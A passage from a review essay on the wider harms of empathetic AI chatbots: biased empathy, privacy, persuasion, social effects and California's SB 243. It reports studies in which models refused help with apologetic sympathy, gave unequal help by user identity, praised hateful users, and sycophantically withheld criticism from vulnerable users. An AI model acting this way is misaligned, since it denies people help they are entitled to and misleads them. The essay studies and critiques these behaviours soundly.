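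Short-term feedback can also miss benefits, as it would have with the exercise coach if Li and colleagues are right. The case for longer measurement is therefore stronger than the case for expecting harm. The choice of measure would still matter. Denton and colleagues note that recommendation systems, such as those that pick videos, moved from counting clicks to tracking whether users stayed for months, but often served them no better. A developer who trained a model on continued use would face the same problem with Kirk and colleagues' participants, who wanted more of the relationship-seeking models even as they came to enjoy them less.

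## Interests beyond the individual user

A user who rates a chatbot's empathy has seen only their own conversation, so they can't tell whether it would have replied more coldly to someone of another race, or whether it is just as kind to people who hate them. Their rating also doesn't measure what happens to the private information they typed or the effects on their friends. Researchers have studied all of these issues, but some of the strongest claims have been argued for and not yet shown empirically.

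### Whether everyone gets the same empathy

Gabriel, Puri and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Relate*, tested whether GPT-4 showed less empathy to some groups of people seeking mental-health support. They collected 12,513 Reddit posts and had GPT-4 guess each poster's race, age and gender from clues in the text, such as a mention of a hairstyle. GPT-4 then replied to a sample of 878 posts, and automatic classifiers scored the replies on EPITOME's three mechanisms.

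Replies to authors whom GPT-4 took to be Black scored lower than replies to authors whose race it couldn't guess. The gap is 2% to 13% in the article's abstract but 2% to 15% in its introduction. The introduction also reports a gap of 5% to 17% for authors taken to be Asian. The gap was no longer significant when the researchers told GPT-4 to take race, gender and age into account.

People in different groups may write about different problems, so Gabriel and colleagues also ran an experiment that kept the problem the same. They took 11 posts with no clues to the author's identity and added either a statement such as "I am a 32yo Black woman" or a subtler hint. On EPITOME's scale from 0 to 2, GPT-4's emotional reactions averaged 1.34 for Black authors and 1.36 for White ones. Crowdworkers who answered the same posts averaged 0.70 and 0.88. Eleven posts are too few to rule out a small bias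 in GPT-4, but most of the gap on real posts probably came from what people wrote or how they wrote it. A model that responds less warmly to the way one group tends to describe its distress would still be unfair to that group.

Tests of later models have had mixed results. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Biased Oracle*, had GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 deliver diagnoses to invented patients, using 156 prompts. They found no significant difference in empathy between European, African and Asian patients, or between men and women. Both models were less emotionally expressive with patients who had a medical degree. But *Are LLMs Empathetic to All?* (2025), which covers four models and 315 invented users, reports that empathy varied with age, culture and gender.

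Goel, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *CompAIssionate Other*, ran a larger version of the experiment with added identities. They added a sentence such as "I'm Black" or "I'm White" to the start of 1,307 posts about distress, suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and gave the posts to six models. The models recognised suicide risk and offered crisis lines at almost the same rates whichever identity the writer disclosed. The researchers did not score empathy, so this isn't a replication of the earlier result.

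The models differed in how they explained the distress. Gemini 3.8 Flash attributed it to a marginalised identity in 4.6% of replies in one collection of posts and 8.7% in another, although the writers had made no such connection. It did the same for majority identities in only 0.5% and 0.3% of replies. The rates were highest for immigrants, at 14% and 34%. When a post about worries over rent began "I'm White", the reply mentioned "financial worries", but when it began "I'm an immigrant", the same sentence mentioned "your immigration status" instead.

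An empathy score might reward this mistake. Goel and colleagues point out that schemes such as EPITOME give credit for interpreting a person's experience, and a wrong interpretation can still count. Detailed instructions, written with a clinician's help, cut these unsupported explanations to under 1% of replies. But the models then mentioned identity less overall, which could be a loss for someone whose distress does come from discrimination.

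A reply can also score high on empathy while refusing to help. Cuadra, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Empathy?*, had GPT-4 answer one despairing Reddit post 65 times, with instructions to be empathetic. In 61 replies, it said it was really sorry but couldn't provide the help the person needed. A classifier built on EPITOME gave all 61 the top mark for emotional reactions, and a lower mark to the four replies that offered practical steps. GPT-4 gave the same refusal to users who asked for advice about healthcare and described themselves as neurodivergent, depressed or fat, while a "neurotypical" user got a list of six steps. *How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior?* (2026) reports no such avoidance in 450 later replies, but it covers different identities.

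### Empathy for people with hateful views

Cuadra and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with various user identities, including some defined by hatred of others. In one exchange, a self-described Nazi with a job and a loving family wrote that life seemed pointless. By default, GPT-3.5 sympathised and then condemned Nazism. When the researchers told it to be an empathetic chatbot, it only sympathised. Both models almost always condemned such views by default, but often failed to address them when told to be empathetic. GPT-3.5 also called a gay user brave and credited a homophobic user with courage when both sent the same message.

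Cuadra and colleagues found that the instruction had an effect, although they give examples rather than rates and ran each combination of identity and prompt only once. They also argue that the missing condemnation is harmful, but they did not measure whether such replies harden or soften anyone's views. One objection is that a despairing Nazi needs help too, and that a lecture may end the conversation before he gets any. The objection is weaker if the praise extends to the hatred itself, as it did when GPT-3.5 told an anti-Muslim user that it took courage to confront emotions as complex as "identifying as anti-muslim". That user might rate the reply highly, but the rating would not reflect the reply's effect on the Muslims he meets.

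Newer models have a related weakness. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compares how models judge a person's actions as outside observers with what they tell that person directly. When addressing the user, the models left out between 27.7% (Claude) and 46.3% (Llama) of their critical judgements, and emotionally vulnerable users were less likely to get honest feedback. The study covers users' conduct rather than hateful ideologies, so it remains an open question whether a current model would stop condemning Nazism when told to be empathetic.

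### What people tell an empathetic chatbot

Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*, interviewed 21 Americans who had perceived empathy from a chatbot. Almost all said they shared more when a chatbot seemed empathetic, including details of grief and trauma, and most took no steps to protect their privacy. A few assumed that the makers of an empathetic chatbot would take better care of users' data.

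Most participants did not believe that the chatbot shared their feelings or cared about them. They opened up because it was helpful and seemed to understand them. One man found it easier to talk without real empathy, because he felt no embarrassment in front of a computer program. Reminding users that a chatbot has no feelings may therefore do little to protect their privacy.

Empathy could also put people off. Two participants felt manipulated when a chatbot failed at a task and then responded to their frustration instead of fixing the problem. One of them said this made her less open.

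These are people's own accounts, and the researchers deliberately recruited users who had found chatbots empathetic, so the interviews can't establish how much empathy increases disclosure. Experiments on older systems also suggest that it does increase disclosure. Cuadra and colleagues describe research in which people disclosed more to a chatbot that talked about its own feelings than to one that didn't. They also describe a study in which veterans reported more symptoms of post-traumatic stress to a computer agent that built rapport than on an anonymous form. Such disclosure could help someone get treatment. Whether it does harm depends on who can read the conversation later and what they do with it.

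People's troubles also tend to involve other people. One of Cao and colleagues' participants told ChatGPT about a difficult client. He could choose to risk his own privacy, but he also risked the privacy of the client, who had no say in the decision.

### Influence on decisions

If people trust an agent that seems to care, its owner could use that trust to sell them things or ask for money. In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent's expressed personality, which is broader than empathy, affects how much people give to charity. They had 360 people chat for three minutes with one of eight versions of GPT-4o, which asked them to support a fictional wildlife charity. The versions were optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational in their arguments. Each participant then decided how much of a virtual €10 to donate.

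Donations did not differ significantly between the eight personalities (p = 0.07). People gave slightly more to the pessimistic agents, but the difference was only borderline significant (p = 0.05). They found these agents less trustworthy and less competent, and felt worse after talking to them. A company that judged its agents by users' ratings would have picked the optimistic ones, even though they raised no more money.

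Genç and colleagues report that each extra point of "situational empathy" was associated with €1.89 more in donations. The term refers to the user's feeling for the charity's cause, not empathy expressed by the agent, and the agent's personality had no significant effect on it. People who already cared about wildlife may simply have felt more empathy and given more.

The researchers conclude that agents could manipulate people by shaping their emotions. This is possible, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. The agents' personalities clearly changed how people felt but did not clearly change what they gave. The experiment also had no group that decided without an agent, so it can't show whether any of the eight agents persuaded anyone. To isolate the effect of empathy, researchers would need to compare agents that make the same request with and without expressing concern for the user.

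### Easy comfort and other people

The sociologist Sherry Turkle has long argued that machines offer companionship without the demands of friendship, and that people who get used to this may expect less from one another. The second claim is a prediction rather than a finding. Cuadra and colleagues quote her on sociable toys such as Furby, which "foster the illusion that they care for us in return".

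Jiao, Murali and Afroogh (2026) raise a similar worry about young people in *AI Empathy Erodes Cognitive Autonomy in Younger Users*. The article is a position paper and reports no experiment on young people, though its title reads like a finding. They argue that teenagers learn to manage their emotions partly by coping with friction, such as a friend who disagrees with them. Like Denton and colleagues, they argue that training on immediate approval teaches models to comfort, and they add that the approval comes from adult raters with adult preferences. They conclude that teenagers who rely on these models miss the practice they need.

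The first two steps are plausible, but the last one needs evidence from teenagers. Jiao and colleagues cite a survey of 666 people in which those who used AI more scored lower on critical thinking (a correlation of −0.68). That survey covered AI use in general rather than empathy, and people who think less critically may be more inclined to use AI.

Jiao and colleagues also answer objections. They accept that comfort reduces distress in a crisis, but say that this is a poor measure of whether a young person is developing well. Their remedy is to subtract a penalty from the training reward when a reply's emotional tone is too close to the user's:

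reward = helpfulness − 0.1 × max(0, similarity − 0.3)

A reply with a similarity of 0.8 would lose 0.05 points. The formula may penalise the wrong thing. If a girl writes that everyone at school hates her, "That sounds really painful. What makes you think it's everyone?" might lose points for echoing her sadness, while a calm "Yes, they probably do dislike you" might lose none. Jiao and colleagues also propose that a second model penalise replies that endorse distorted beliefs, which comes closer to targeting the harm they describe.

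The opposing argument is that many people have nobody suitable to turn to, so a chatbot doesn't replace anyone. Some evidence suggests that human support is scarce and uneven. On the forums that Gabriel and colleagues studied, posters received an average of 4.5 replies if they were taken to be Asian, 5.6 if White and 17.3 if Black. The replies to Black posters were slightly less empathetic than those to White posters, even though they were more numerous.

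There is also evidence that AI can write good supportive responses. *Empathy on Demand* (2026) describes an experiment in which 431 people rated responses to someone facing verbal harassment. They rated GPT-4o's responses higher than those of ordinary people and mental-health professionals for taking the person's perspective, validating feelings and encouraging action. But participants judged responses to a set scenario, and no scenario was shown without a response. Testing the argument from scarcity requires comparing a chatbot with no help, among people who would otherwise have had none. The Therabot trial came closest, since its comparison group was on a waiting list.

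Both arguments can be right about different people. A chatbot may be the only listener for a night-shift worker new to a city, and it may also be the reason a teenager stops calling a friend. Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week trial of an affirming chatbot can't show which effect is more common, because all its participants had signed up for a study and it did not separate those with close friends from those without.

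### What one law counts as harm

California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, was one of the first laws written for companion chatbots. As passed, it lists particular dangers that operators must act on, without defining harm in general. Operators must tell users that they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person might think otherwise. They must have a procedure to stop the chatbot producing content about suicide or self-harm, which includes referring users at risk to a crisis service. If they know a user is a child, they must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and they must take measures against sexually explicit material.

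From July 2027, the law requires operators to tell the state each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service, and to use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thinking. A rise in referrals could mean that more users are in danger or that the chatbot has become better at detecting danger. The law doesn't require operators to measure loneliness, dependence or effects on relationships, and its rules don't cover medical advice such as the suggestion that the man with the tight chest should rest.

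### Measures that would detect these effects

*Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (2026) points out that most research on bias tests models with invented identities and involves no real users. Such tests can show that a reply changes when the identity does, but not how the reply feels to the person receiving it. Raters' backgrounds may matter too. In *The Pursuit of Empathy* (2025), non-White participants rated one model's replies 3.81 for empathy and White participants rated them 3.53, though the difference was not statistically significant. The measures below therefore combine tests of the model with evidence from people.

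| Effect | What would detect it |
|---|---|
| Unequal empathy between groups | Replies to the same message with only the identity changed, checked for refusals and unsupported assumptions as well as empathy, plus ratings by real recipients from each group |
| Empathy that endorses hateful views | Separate scores for acknowledging the user's feelings and for approving of the view, with and without an instruction to be empathetic |
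| Loss of privacy | The number of sensitive details, including details about other people, that users reveal to more and less empathetic versions of one chatbot, assigned at random |
| Influence on decisions | Real choices, such as donations or purchases, compared between an empathetic agent, a neutral agent and no agent |
| Weaker human relationships | Time spent with others and reports from friends or family over several months, compared with a group that has no chatbot, with separate results for people who have nobody to turn to |
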